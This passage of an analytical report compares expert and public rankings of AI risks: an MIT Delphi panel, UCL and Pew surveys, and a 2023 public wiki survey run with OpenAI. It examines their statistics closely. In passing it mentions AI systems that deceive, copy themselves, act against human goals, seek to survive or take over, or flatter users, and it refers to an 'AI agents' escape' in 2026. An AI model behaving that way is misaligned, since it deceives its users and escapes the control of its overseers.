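The 24 risks came from a catalogue in which researchers had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. Panel members needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. They answered from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 completed all three rounds.

Panellists rated only the risks they said they had expertise in. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The table gives the scale's thresholds for two of its ten kinds of harm.

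| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

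A risk's mean severity is the average of its severity levels, weighted by probability. If an expert gives the five levels 10, 20, 30, 20 and 20 points out of 100, the mean severity is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.2.

Panellists made these estimates for the study's two scenarios, "business as usual" and "pragmatic mitigations", in which institutions make practical efforts to reduce the risks. These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual.

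| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

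"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can, for example, deceive people, help design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse or an accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to cause harm, so a model that helps someone make a pathogen could count under either. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states releasing unsafe systems because they are racing each other. "Power centralisation" means that whoever owns powerful AI gains wealth and control at everyone else's expense.

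The order within the top five means very little, because the mean severities differ by at most 0.05 and the intervals for the chance of catastrophe overlap. Ranking by the chance of catastrophe would also change which risks make the list. Experts put that chance at about 17 per cent for misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human goals, well above their estimate for false information.

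The scale contains value judgements that the panel never voted on. It puts a loss of $100 billion at the same level as a million deaths, or $100,000 a death. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, or $10,000 a death, but raised it after a trial with six experts because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and that permanent authoritarian rule, which the scale also calls catastrophic, may be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. An advocate of public priorities would say that specialists have no special authority on such comparisons.

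Mean severity also differs from expected harm. A risk that is certain to cause a few dozen deaths scores 3. So does a risk with an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic, although its expected death toll is more than 500,000 if the catastrophe is measured in lives. This happens because the scale rises in equal steps while the harm rises by factors of a hundred or more. To rank risks by expected harm, a developer would have to use the original probabilities and assign its own value to each severity level.

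### The same panel in a different order

Saeri and colleagues also asked every panellist which three of the 24 risks concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation (23.5 per cent) and large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1 per cent). Dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (people no longer sharing a common set of facts) tied for fourth at 21.6 per cent. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received about 12.5 per cent (3 ÷ 24), so even the top concern was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been by chance.

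Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth among these concerns but 20th by severity. A developer could therefore cite the same 272 experts to justify putting overreliance in the top third of its list or near the bottom.

Part of the difference may come from who answered each question. The whole panel chose which risks concerned them, but only the 111 people who claimed expertise in overreliance could rate its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about risks outside their own fields, or that the experts cared about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

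The second explanation fits overreliance particularly well. The researchers' definition includes emotional dependence, weaker social ties and a loss of autonomy, but the scale's ten kinds of harm don't include loneliness, poor mental health or lost skill. An expert who thought that millions of people would stop thinking for themselves had no obvious place to record that. The scale also had no place for harm to AI systems themselves, and the researchers left that risk out of their main charts but kept overreliance in. The public's high ranking of cognitive dependency in Anthropic's survey is closer to what the experts said when they could answer without the scale.

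The severity ranking also combines ratings from different groups of specialists, ranging from 163 people for AI systems that nobody can explain to 34 for environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may be especially worried about their own fields. If some fields attract more worried people than others, the ranking partly reflects that. Specialists put the chance of catastrophe from environmental harm at 12 per cent even with pragmatic mitigations, as high as for weapons and cyberattacks. That may be a sound judgement, but it comes from the smallest group of raters and covers only the next five years.

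The order changes again in the second scenario, which assumes pragmatic mitigations. Five risks still had more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, but environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment, had replaced competitive dynamics and false information among them. The chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from 16.6 to 7 per cent, a drop of about 58 per cent, while the chance from power centralisation fell from 18 to 11 per cent, a drop of about 39 per cent. A developer interested in avertable harm might see this as a reason to concentrate on competition.

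That reading would be risky. The researchers described the mitigations in a single sentence, so each expert may have imagined different policies, and they did not ask which measures would work or what those measures would cost. One company also can't end a race, and Saeri and colleagues think competition policy and labour protections suit some of the persistent risks better than developers' safety teams do. The panel still rated developers of general-purpose AI as highly responsible, typically 4 or 5 out of 5, for nearly all 24 risks. Panellists gave only one overall rating for responsibility, so a 5 could mean that a developer ought to act, can act, or is helping to cause the problem.

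### AI researchers and the British public

Most of the MIT panel works on AI risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, run from University College London, of 4,260 people who build or study AI systems more broadly. The team invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had posted papers in four areas of AI research between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, before the AI agents' escape in the summer of 2026.

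O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey, but they analysed answers from only 4.3 per cent of those invited. About 77 per cent of this group worked in universities or research organisations, and 81 per cent were men. The survey team assumes that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply. Researchers who think worrying about AI is a waste of time are presumably underrepresented.

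The researchers answered a question from a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, which had given the British public a fixed list of ways AI could harm people's lives. Both groups chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact.

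This is good evidence that AI researchers and the public can share priorities, but the two groups aren't perfectly matched. They answered in different years, and the researchers worked in 92 countries while the public sample was British. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial divergence between researchers in Britain and the rest on any major issue. The list may also have helped to produce the agreement, because both groups chose from the same few everyday harms and had limited room to disagree. A specialist in biological weapons might have wanted an item that the list didn't include.

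The two groups disagreed much more about benefits. Among researchers, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the public. Fewer than 1 per cent of researchers thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the public. So people can agree about which harms come first while disagreeing about whether the technology is worth having. A developer that asks only whether people feel positive or negative about AI may wrongly conclude that the two groups rank its risks very differently.

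### What researchers wrote in their own words

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Existential risk, the danger that advanced AI causes extinction or another irreversible catastrophe, got 3.4 per cent.

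They present this last figure as a corrective to the attention that long-term, speculative dangers receive. It shows that few AI researchers put extinction first, but not how many consider it a serious danger, because someone who ranks it second among fifty worries counts the same as someone who finds it absurd. The question is better for finding neglected topics than for estimating how much weight each risk deserves.

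The figure also depends on how finely the researchers divided the answers. They counted alignment and control (4.0 per cent), the development of advanced AI (2.0), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0) separately. Combined with existential risk, these would make up as much as 12.0 per cent of answers, or less if some answers fell into more than one category, and could rank ahead of malicious use. This grouping may be too broad, since a person who worries about alignment may be thinking of a faulty medical program and not of extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues also combine some categories, noting that nearly 25 per cent of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. That grouping would put concerns about how people use AI far ahead of anything else.

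Overreliance also changes position when related concerns are combined. Overuse (3.3 per cent), blind trust in AI (3.0) and loss of skills (2.3) look minor when listed separately, but together they come to as much as 8.6 per cent, about level with misinformation. This shows why it matters that the Carnegie Mellon researchers had specialists decide what counted as one risk before anyone ranked the risks.

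The question format also changed the researchers' priorities. The use of personal data without consent was among their top three concerns on the closed list. When they could name one worry, only 4.0 per cent wrote about privacy and a further 1.1 per cent about how companies obtain training data. Customer service, the British public's fourth choice, has no category of its own among the researchers' written answers. Respondents may readily tick it on a list even if they would not have thought to mention it.

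The researchers' concerns also varied with their beliefs about the future of AI. About half (51 per cent) agreed that artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people across most mental tasks, is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who didn't. Hype was the main worry for only 2 per cent of those who agreed, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. The researchers have similar training and read many of the same papers, so their disagreement over catastrophic risk seems to come largely from different forecasts. If that is right, more technical knowledge alone won't settle the disagreement.

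Only 0.1 per cent of the unprompted answers concerned the public's lack of involvement in governing AI. When asked, though, most researchers agreed that the technology industry has too big a role in setting priorities for AI research.

### Four concerns, matched word for word

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) allows a closer comparison, because Pew Research Center asked Americans and experts living in the United States the same questions. Pew surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October. It had recruited the adults through random samples of home addresses, and it weighted their answers to match the population. The experts were authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences, which covered subjects from technical research to business and ethics. Pew couldn't weight the experts' answers because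 nobody has reliable figures on the makeup of the whole population of AI experts, so the results represent only those who replied.

One chapter, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, gives the share of each group that was extremely or very concerned about particular harms.

| Concern | Public | Public's order | Experts | Experts' order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 1 | 70% | 1 |
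| Less connection between people | 57% | 2 | 37% | 3 |
| Job loss | 56% | 3 | 25% | 4 |
| Biased decisions | 55% | 4 | 55% | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation, introduced earlier, measures how similar the two orders are. The differences in rank are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and their squares add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 6 ÷ (4 × 15) = 0.4. This suggests moderate agreement. But with only four items, two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well more than a third of the time, because nine of the 24 possible orders match the experts' order this closely or better.

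The public's order is also uncertain. Connection, jobs and bias are within two points of each other, and the margin of error for the public sample is 1.6 points. If bias had ranked second, with connection and jobs each one place lower, the public's order would have matched the experts' exactly (ρ = 1). If jobs had ranked second and connection third, ρ would be 0.2. A rank correlation alone is therefore a poor basis for judging whether the public agrees with experts.

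Experts and the public are equally concerned about bias and nearly so about inaccurate information, but the public is 20 points more concerned about lost connection and 31 points more concerned about jobs. Experts also distinguish much more sharply between the four harms, with figures ranging from 25 to 70 per cent, compared with 55 to 66 per cent for the public. A developer could conclude from these figures that the public is probably most concerned about inaccurate information, but could learn little about how it ranks the other three.

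The groups partly disagree about the facts on jobs. Pew found that 64 per cent of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39 per cent of the experts. But more of the experts than the public expected fewer jobs for truck drivers (62 per cent compared with 33 per cent). Ron Theusch, the Minnesota driver who fears driverless trucks, was closer to the experts than to the public on this question.

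Experts may also worry less because they expect to do well. McClain and colleagues report that 76 per cent of the experts thought AI was more likely to benefit them personally than to harm them, compared with 24 per cent of the public. Expecting to benefit doesn't make a machine-learning professor's forecast of the labour market wrong, but her low level of concern is little evidence of how much other people's unemployment should count. A developer deciding that has reason to ask the people who expect to lose their jobs.

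The concerns Pew compared also included impersonation and the misuse of personal data, which worried most people in both groups, but more of the public than the experts. None of the concerns compared was about pathogens, hacking or loss of control. The survey therefore shows that experts and the public share some everyday concerns, but it doesn't test whether they agree about the risks for which developers have built their strictest safeguards.

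### Experts against experts

Pew's male and female experts differed widely on AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Sixty-three per cent of the men expected it to be positive, compared with 36 per cent of the women and 17 per cent of the public as a whole, so the women were closer to the public than to their male colleagues.

Gender doesn't explain the gap on jobs, however, since male and female experts were similarly worried about job loss. It explains only a little of the gap on human connection, about which 45 per cent of the women and 35 per cent of the men were highly concerned. In a group of experts with equal numbers of women and men, the figure would be 40 per cent, still 17 points below the public. Recruiting more women to expert panels would be a good idea for other reasons, but it wouldn't replace asking the public.

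Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and compared them with the public. To study the range of views within each group, they used a statistical method, latent profile analysis, to sort people into types with similar patterns of answers about AI's risks and benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues report the results.

| Type | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
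| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The most common type of scientist saw both high risks and high benefits, and there were twice as many of these scientists as simply positive ones. The smaller figures in each row add up to 64.1, so about 64 per cent of the scientists could each be paired with a member of the public of the same type. These are general attitudes, not rankings of particular risks, but they make it hard to speak of a single expert view that the public either shares or rejects.

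Forecasters' estimates differ from those of risk specialists. Saeri and colleagues concede that they chose their panel for its knowledge of AI risks, not for a record of accurate predictions. They cite research on long-range forecasting in which specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than did superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. Earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, compared with the panel's 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities alone. But those tournaments counted only disasters that killed about 800 million people, while the panel's threshold was a million deaths or a large enough loss of another kind, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from the threshold and how much from the people making the estimates.

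Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the panel's estimates as if the risks were independent, because catastrophes from different risks are probably correlated and the panel never estimated a joint probability. The panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks, so assuming independence would give a chance of at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85 per cent that at least one catastrophe happens by 2030. Some of the categories also overlap, so panellists may have counted the same disaster more than once. A developer that put all 24 estimates into one budget would make the same mistake as someone who combined them in this way. It would need forecasts for separate events, preferably made by superforecasters as well as biologists and security specialists.

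Whether experts and the public disagree depends on the risk. Nearly everyone ranks misinformation near the top. On jobs, the widest gap is between the public and the AI conference speakers in Pew's survey. The MIT panellists who claimed expertise in inequality and unemployment took that risk very seriously, giving it an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe even after pragmatic mitigations. On weapons and loss of control, the AI researchers' answers look more like the public's than the MIT panel's, since few of the researchers named extinction first and rogue AI came last on Anthropic's list. Some of that contrast must come from the questions, because asking for the chance of a million deaths draws more attention to disasters than asking for one personal worry.

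People who work for frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, are almost missing from this evidence. Only nine members of the MIT panel did, or 4 per cent of those who stated an employer. The University College London and Pew surveys include people from industry, but neither separates the safety staff of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic from everyone else who works on AI in business. The limited evidence suggests that experts' views vary with their employer. In Pew's survey, 60 per cent of experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those in private companies. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers in firms were more likely than academics to think the public worries too much. When a developer says that its priorities follow expert opinion, these surveys can show whether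 those priorities match the opinions of outside experts, but not how its own staff would rank the risks if they answered anonymously.

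## The 2023 public ranking run with OpenAI

Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans voted on statements about AI safety. OpenAI had agreed beforehand to consider the result and respond to it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, published in October 2023, presents the method, the scores, six recommendations and OpenAI's reply. The organisation's co-directors were Saffron Huang, a former DeepMind research engineer, and Divya Siddarth, who had worked on AI governance at Microsoft.

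### A question the company could act on

The organisers first looked for a decision that public answers could change. They considered the data that goes into a model, the human feedback that shapes its answers, and the terms of service, but chose evaluations. In a public conversation with OpenAI's Lama Ahmad in July 2023 (OpenAI Forum, *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems*), they argued that a company has to understand what its models do before it can make most other decisions about them. Ahmad at first doubted that this was the right question to ask the public, but came to like it because AI companies can act on the answer.

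The organisers also liked evaluations because they are cumulative. If some people fear manipulation and others fear bias, a company can build a test for each without anyone having to agree on which matters more. This works only while the company has the resources to build every test. Huang also wanted a list that would direct resources to the most important risks first, and for that purpose the order matters a great deal.

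Siddarth thought it pointless to ask people which evaluations they would design, so participants completed a sentence about what they wanted to ensure "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". The wording doesn't mention risks, so people could answer with a harm to prevent, a rule to pass or a person to put in charge. The organisers ranked all three kinds of answer on one list.

In *Aligning Technology Development with Public Input*, Huang told Scott that citizens' assemblies are useful but too slow and expensive for the many smaller decisions that a company like OpenAI makes. The organisers therefore used a wiki survey, in which people vote on pairs of statements and may add their own. They wanted a representative sample because, as they said in the July conversation, a company that talks only to its users may find just "the most enthusiastic people in the room".

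The organisers said the sample matched national figures on age, gender, income and region. Half the participants were women, 37.3 per cent lived in the South and 18.6 per cent were 65 or older. The published breakdown doesn't include education or political party. Party could matter because the main finding concerned regulation, and Democrats and Republicans differ on how serious AI's risks are. The organisers told prospective participants that the results would inform decisions at leading AI labs. People who thought no company would listen had less reason to take part, and matching on age and income can't correct for that.

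### The statements people could vote on

The organisers wrote 92 seed statements to start the voting. Some named a type of harm, some concerned who uses AI or feels its effects, and others concerned who should measure the risks, how often, and whether the public should see the results. Each seed corresponded to something a researcher might evaluate. For example, "The language model does not pretend to be human" represented the concern that people might mistake a system for a person.

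Participants added 44 statements that passed moderation, bringing the total to 136. The organisers wrote about two thirds of the list, but participants wrote all five of the top-ranked statements.

The moderation rules, which the organisers fixed in advance, excluded duplicates, nonsense, and statements that were hateful, offensive, irrelevant or impossible for the organisers to act on. Their example of the last kind was a call for humankind not to be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". This rule was reasonable for an exercise meant to choose evaluations, because a demand that nobody build a model doesn't suggest a way to test one. But it meant that nobody could vote for stopping AI, so the results can't show how many participants would have preferred that to everything else on the list. Huang had told Scott that ordinary design consultations leave out questions such as whether people should be developing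 a technology in a particular way at all, but her own team's rule excluded the most direct answer to that question, that people should not develop AI.

The ten statements at the two ends of the ranking were as follows, with shortened wording.

| Participants wanted to make sure that … | Priority score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand what AI models are and how they work; overreliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern | 67 |
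| There are sufficient regulations to make AI a positive for society | 66 |
| There are controls for fact checking, detecting hate speech and violence, and refusing harmful questions | 64 |
| AI is used to help people, not hurt them | 64 |
| AI is not used for subversive purposes, and those with access to its development are transparent | 63 |
| People are not getting overly attached to chatbots as romantic partners or friends | 37 |
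| The model "does just repeat" what its user will agree with | 37 |
| AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| AI models are free to speak as they wish, as people are | 33 |
| Regulations and disclaimers go, and AI runs wild | 20 |

### What a score of 67 means

The exercise ran on All Our Ideas, a free website for wiki surveys. Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, describe how it worked in its early years. The site picks two statements, the participant chooses one or says she can't decide, and the site picks two more. It shows pairs with few votes more often, so that statements added late can catch up. The score that participants see comes from a short formula:

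score = (wins + 1) ÷ (wins + losses + 2) × 100

A statement that nobody has voted on scores 1 ÷ 2 × 100 = 50. After two wins and one loss, it scores 3 ÷ 5 × 100 = 60. After a few hundred votes, the added 1 and 2 hardly matter, so the score is close to the percentage of contests won.

The organisers say their priority score is based on the ratio of wins to losses. Taken literally, this would give a statement with 67 wins and 33 losses a score of about 2. OpenRefine's *About Goal Posts*, which explains how users of a data-cleaning program ranked new features on the same platform, defines the score as wins divided by all votes. The organisers almost certainly meant this definition, since it fits a scale from 0 to 100.

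A score of 67 therefore means that participants chose the statement in about two thirds of its pairings with other statements on the list. It doesn't mean that 67 per cent of Americans worry about overreliance. The score also depends on which other statements are on the list. If the organisers had added 20 absurd statements, participants would have chosen every sensible one more often, and its score would have risen even though nobody's opinion of it had changed. A vote also counts the same whether the participant barely prefers one statement or thinks the other is ridiculous.

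Participants seem to have agreed more about what they didn't want than about what should come first. The top statement scored 17 points above the midpoint of 50, while the bottom one scored 30 points below it. The top five statements were within four points of each other, and the bottom five were spread over 17.

### Whether 67 differs from 63

The organisers' report prints the scores without vote counts or margins of error, so readers can't calculate how precise the scores are. In July 2023 the organisers had said that they planned to publish nearly everything except sensitive personal data. An earlier wiki survey gives an idea of the likely size of the error in the scores.

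In 2010 and 2011 New York's city government used All Our Ideas to collect proposals for a greener city. Salganik and Levy report 26,727 valid votes from 1,436 people, or about 18.6 each. If the 1,000 Americans voted at the same rate, they cast about 18,600 votes. Each vote involves two statements, so an average statement took part in 18,600 × 2 ÷ 136 ≈ 274 contests. The 95 per cent margin of error for a score of 67 would then be

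1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 274) ≈ 0.056, or 5.6 points.

The margin for a score of 63 would be 5.7 points, and the margin for the difference between the two scores would be √(5.6² + 5.7²) ≈ 8 points. The actual difference is 4 points, so on these assumptions first place is statistically tied with fifth place and with any other statement that scored 60 or more. Separating 67 from 63 would take about 1,100 votes per statement, or roughly 75 votes per participant. Participants may have voted that often, but nothing in the published figures indicates that they did.

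The highest of the 136 uncertain scores is also likely to be too high, because a statement usually ranks first partly by chance as well as through support. If the exercise were repeated, the same statement would probably still do well but score a little lower, and perhaps not rank first.

Comparing statements on nearly the same subject gives a rough check on how much the exact places mean. The organisers report that a statement about models not being "used to spread misinformation" came 8th, while one about their not being "used for disinformation" came 35th. Two statements about assessing the risks of AI tools after release came 22nd and 33rd. It is hard to believe that the public considers misinformation a top-ten priority and disinformation a minor matter, though people may have had a reason to treat them differently, since disinformation is deliberate and misinformation need not be. A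 developer that used exact places to decide which test to build first would partly be following chance and wording.

Large differences are much more reliable. Even if each person voted only ten times, the gap between 67 and 37 would be far too wide to be due to chance, as would the gap between 20 and nearly any other number in the table.

### A representative sample of people, but not of votes

Wiki surveys let people vote as often as they like. Salganik and Levy point out that in the simple score, someone who votes 100 times has 100 times the influence of someone who votes once. If 100 of the 1,000 participants had voted 100 times each and the other 900 had voted 10 times each, the first group would have cast 10,000 of the 19,000 votes, more than half. The votes could therefore be unrepresentative of the country even if the participants were representative.

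Voting in New York was very uneven. If the city had counted only the first ten responses from each person who gave at least ten, and ignored everyone else, it would have lost about three quarters of its data. Salganik and Levy designed a slower statistical method that removes the extra influence of heavy voters by estimating what each participant thinks of each statement. Unlike the simple score, it also accounts for the strength of the statements each one was compared with. In their two case studies, the two methods' results had a correlation of about 0.95. Heavy voters therefore may not have changed the general order in 2023, but even with a correlation that high, statements a few points apart could change places.

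A more serious doubt concerns who voted. In its written reply, OpenAI said it took part by "sending the poll to a subset of ChatGPT users". The organisers describe their method only for a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, and they don't explain whether the ChatGPT users voted in the same survey, in a separate copy, or in one whose results they discarded. In the July conversation they said they had so far used "some mixture" of self-selected and representative input, which could fit any of these possibilities.

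A small share of outside votes could change the top of the list. Suppose ChatGPT users cast a fifth of all votes, and a statement won 70 per cent of its contests among the representative participants but only 50 per cent among the users. Its combined score would be 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66, which is four points lower than its score among the representative participants alone. The gap between first and fifth place was also four points. Until the organisers or OpenAI clarify whose votes were counted, the phrase "1,000 demographically representative Americans" describes the people recruited, but perhaps not everyone whose votes produced the ranking.

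### The case for overreliance

The organisers concluded that people want to avoid overreliance on technology they don't understand, the only finding that led to a recommendation for a new evaluation. Only one statement in the ranking supports this conclusion, and it makes two points, that people should fully understand AI models and that relying too much on something they don't understand is a huge concern. A participant who only wanted companies to explain their products would have voted for it, as would one who feared that her children would stop thinking for themselves, and the votes don't show how many of each there were. The organisers' summary also describes the statement as being about systems that "people, and researchers" don't fully understand, although the participant who wrote it didn't mention researchers.

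The organisers sorted all the statements into 15 categories and ranked these by the average score of their statements.

| Place | Category | Number of statements | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight | 5 | Human control and monitoring |
| 2 | Understanding | 5 | Public knowledge, reasons for a system's answers |
| 3 | Governance | 32 | Regulation, accountability, risk management |
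| 4 | Misuse | 19 | Scams, hacking, weapons, disinformation |
| 5 | Performance and truthfulness | 12 | Accuracy and reliability |
| 6 | Advanced AI | 10 | AI taking over or wanting to survive |
| 7 | Ecosystem | 6 | Monopolies and arms races |
| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | 14 | Unequal treatment of groups |
| 9 | Social and economic | 21 | Jobs, inequality, democracy, environment |
| 10 | Legality | 5 | Copyright and obeying the law |
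| 11 | Ethics and behaviour | 18 | Persuasion, privacy, child safety |
| 12 | Cognitive impact | 3 | Critical thinking, literacy, creativity |
| 13 | Wellbeing | 4 | Mental and social health |
| 14 | Accessibility | 9 | Who can use AI and whom it affects |
| 15 | Non-interference | 3 | Harm from heavy-handed rules |

Cognitive impact, the category for which the organisers suggest overreliance tests, came 12th and had only three statements. If the organisers put the winning statement in this category, the other two must have done badly enough to pull the average down. If they put it elsewhere, participants gave low priority to the statements about critical thinking but voted heavily for one that mentioned understanding. In either case, participants showed clearer support for understanding AI than for protecting people's minds from it. But this doesn't prove they were indifferent to that protection,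 since one badly worded statement could have lowered the average of such a small category.

A roundtable that six participants held with OpenAI gives better evidence that overreliance worried people. One woman who used ChatGPT every day compared it to satellite navigation, which had stopped people memorising routes, and said she saw herself "falling into that same trap". Another participant feared that governments would come to rely on AI for decisions until people lost control over their own lives. The organisers drew their definition of overreliance from such remarks. It covers taking less part in decisions, accepting a model's answers uncritically and neglecting other sources of information.

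These are vivid accounts of a real concern, but they don't show how common it is. Survey participants could volunteer for a roundtable. The organisers contacted the first few volunteers, talked to them for 15 to 30 minutes and chose six who were seriously interested and available. People who answer quickly and want to spend an afternoon discussing AI with a company probably think about AI more than most people do.

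Cognitive dependency ranked second of 20 harms in Anthropic's much larger 2025 survey, which suggests that the organisers chose a subject the public cares about. But that survey can't show what Americans thought in June 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for about seven months.

### Oversight above specific harms

The organisers also concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk, since oversight, understanding and governance were the top three categories. They found it especially significant that governance came third because that category had the most statements.

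This comparison gives governance a built-in advantage. Suppose a participant worries equally about scams, bias and false information. If she has to choose between a plan to understand the risks of AI and a rule against one of those harms, the plan is the better choice because it may help with all three. Her choice doesn't mean that governance matters more to her than the harms, since they are the reason she wants it. The statement that AI should help people and not hurt them, which tied for third place, has the same advantage because it is hard to think of a harm it leaves out.

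So a developer can learn from this result that people want someone to watch over AI systems, but not which of its evaluations deserve more staff. The organisers, who had designed the exercise to choose evaluations, recognised part of this problem. They reported that most of the top concerns "tended to go beyond the scope of evaluations".

The category rankings also don't reliably show how the specific risks ranked. Advanced AI came sixth and social and economic effects ninth, but later polls that offered both choices found that Americans feared losing their jobs more than an AI takeover. The ninth-placed category combined jobs with democracy, inequality and the environment, so its average could have been mediocre even if a statement about unemployment was popular. The category counts also add up to 166, not 136, so the organisers seem to have put some statements into more than one category,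 where each could raise or lower several averages.

The organisers' conclusion that people want regulation is better supported. The call to scrap the rules and let AI "run wild" lost about four fifths of its contests, the clearest result of the exercise. But under this finding the organisers don't discuss the statement that AI should be regulated like nuclear weapons, which came third from bottom. Participants liked "sufficient" regulation, which each voter could take to mean the amount she preferred, and disliked both extremes. The wording of the extreme statements may also have hurt them, because neither properly completes the sentence participants were given. For example, the nuclear weapons statement, read literally, means that the participant wants to make sure that "AI models are dangerous".

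### Flattery and attachment near the bottom

The low score for "The language model does just repeat what the person using it will agree with" is almost impossible to interpret. As printed, the statement is a wish for models to flatter their users, which is odd in a survey about safety. A "not" seems to be missing after "does", judging by the seed statement about models not pretending to be human.

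The meaning of the score depends on where the "not" was lost. If participants saw it and the organisers dropped it when they wrote up the results, then 37 means that people gave low priority to preventing sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If it was already missing from the survey, then 37 means that people didn't want a model that flatters them. Some participants may have noticed the mistake and voted as if the "not" were there, in which case the score would mix the two meanings. Developers shouldn't use this score to decide whether to work on sycophancy.

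The statement about romantic or friendly attachment to chatbots does not have this problem. It also scored 37, so it lost nearly two thirds of its contests. Participants placed it near the bottom as a priority for OpenAI, but they may still have thought attachment harmful, since a statement can lose simply because the competing statements seem more urgent.

This makes the demand for work on overreliance harder to interpret. The MIT study's definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence, while the organisers' definition, drawn from their participants, is about thinking and deciding. If OpenAI had adopted the broader definition, it could have claimed public support for testing emotional dependence, even though the participants had placed attachment among the five least popular statements.

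### Six recommendations and a reply

In the July conversation, Huang said people might not trust the organisers to turn public input into policy recommendations, because this involved the organisers' own interpretation. The published recommendations were a large step from the public input.

| Recommendation to companies | Main support the organisers give |
|---|---|
| Monitor effects after release | Statements in 22nd and 33rd place, worries about misuse |
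| Create evaluations for overreliance | The top statement and the roundtable |
| Show that usage policies are enforced | High-ranking statements about misuse |
| Share data on how people really use the models | All four findings taken together |
| Invest in public knowledge and clear communication | The top statement and the roundtable |
| Create forums for public input | The roundtable and the experience of the exercise |

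Several of the proposals make sense whatever the public thinks. On enforcement, the organisers pointed out that judges in six countries, including Colombia and Pakistan, had used ChatGPT in writing their decisions, although OpenAI's policy forbade high-risk government use. They suggested that companies publish total numbers of misuse cases and actions taken against them, as YouTube does. On public knowledge, they described a roundtable participant who learned only that day that he couldn't teach a chatbot new traits by talking to it. The proposal for overreliance was the most detailed. Researchers could measure how often people accept a false claim from a model compared with the same claim from a person, and follow users for longer to see whether their skills decline.

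But these are arguments by the organisers, who used the ranking where it supported them. They cite no high-scoring statement that asked companies to share usage data or called for more public forums. Creating such forums is the kind of work their own organisation does. It would be easier to attribute the recommendations to the public if the organisers had let the 1,000 survey participants vote on them. Instead, they asked the six people at the roundtable for feedback.

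The two sides had also described the exercise's purpose differently. OpenAI had agreed to join the roundtable and to consider and respond to the findings. The Collective Intelligence Project promised on its programme page, *Alignment Assemblies*, that the results "will be used to inform model evaluations and release criteria", as well as standards and regulation. Andresen (2023) repeated the claim about evaluations and release criteria in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, a September article on OpenAI's forum.

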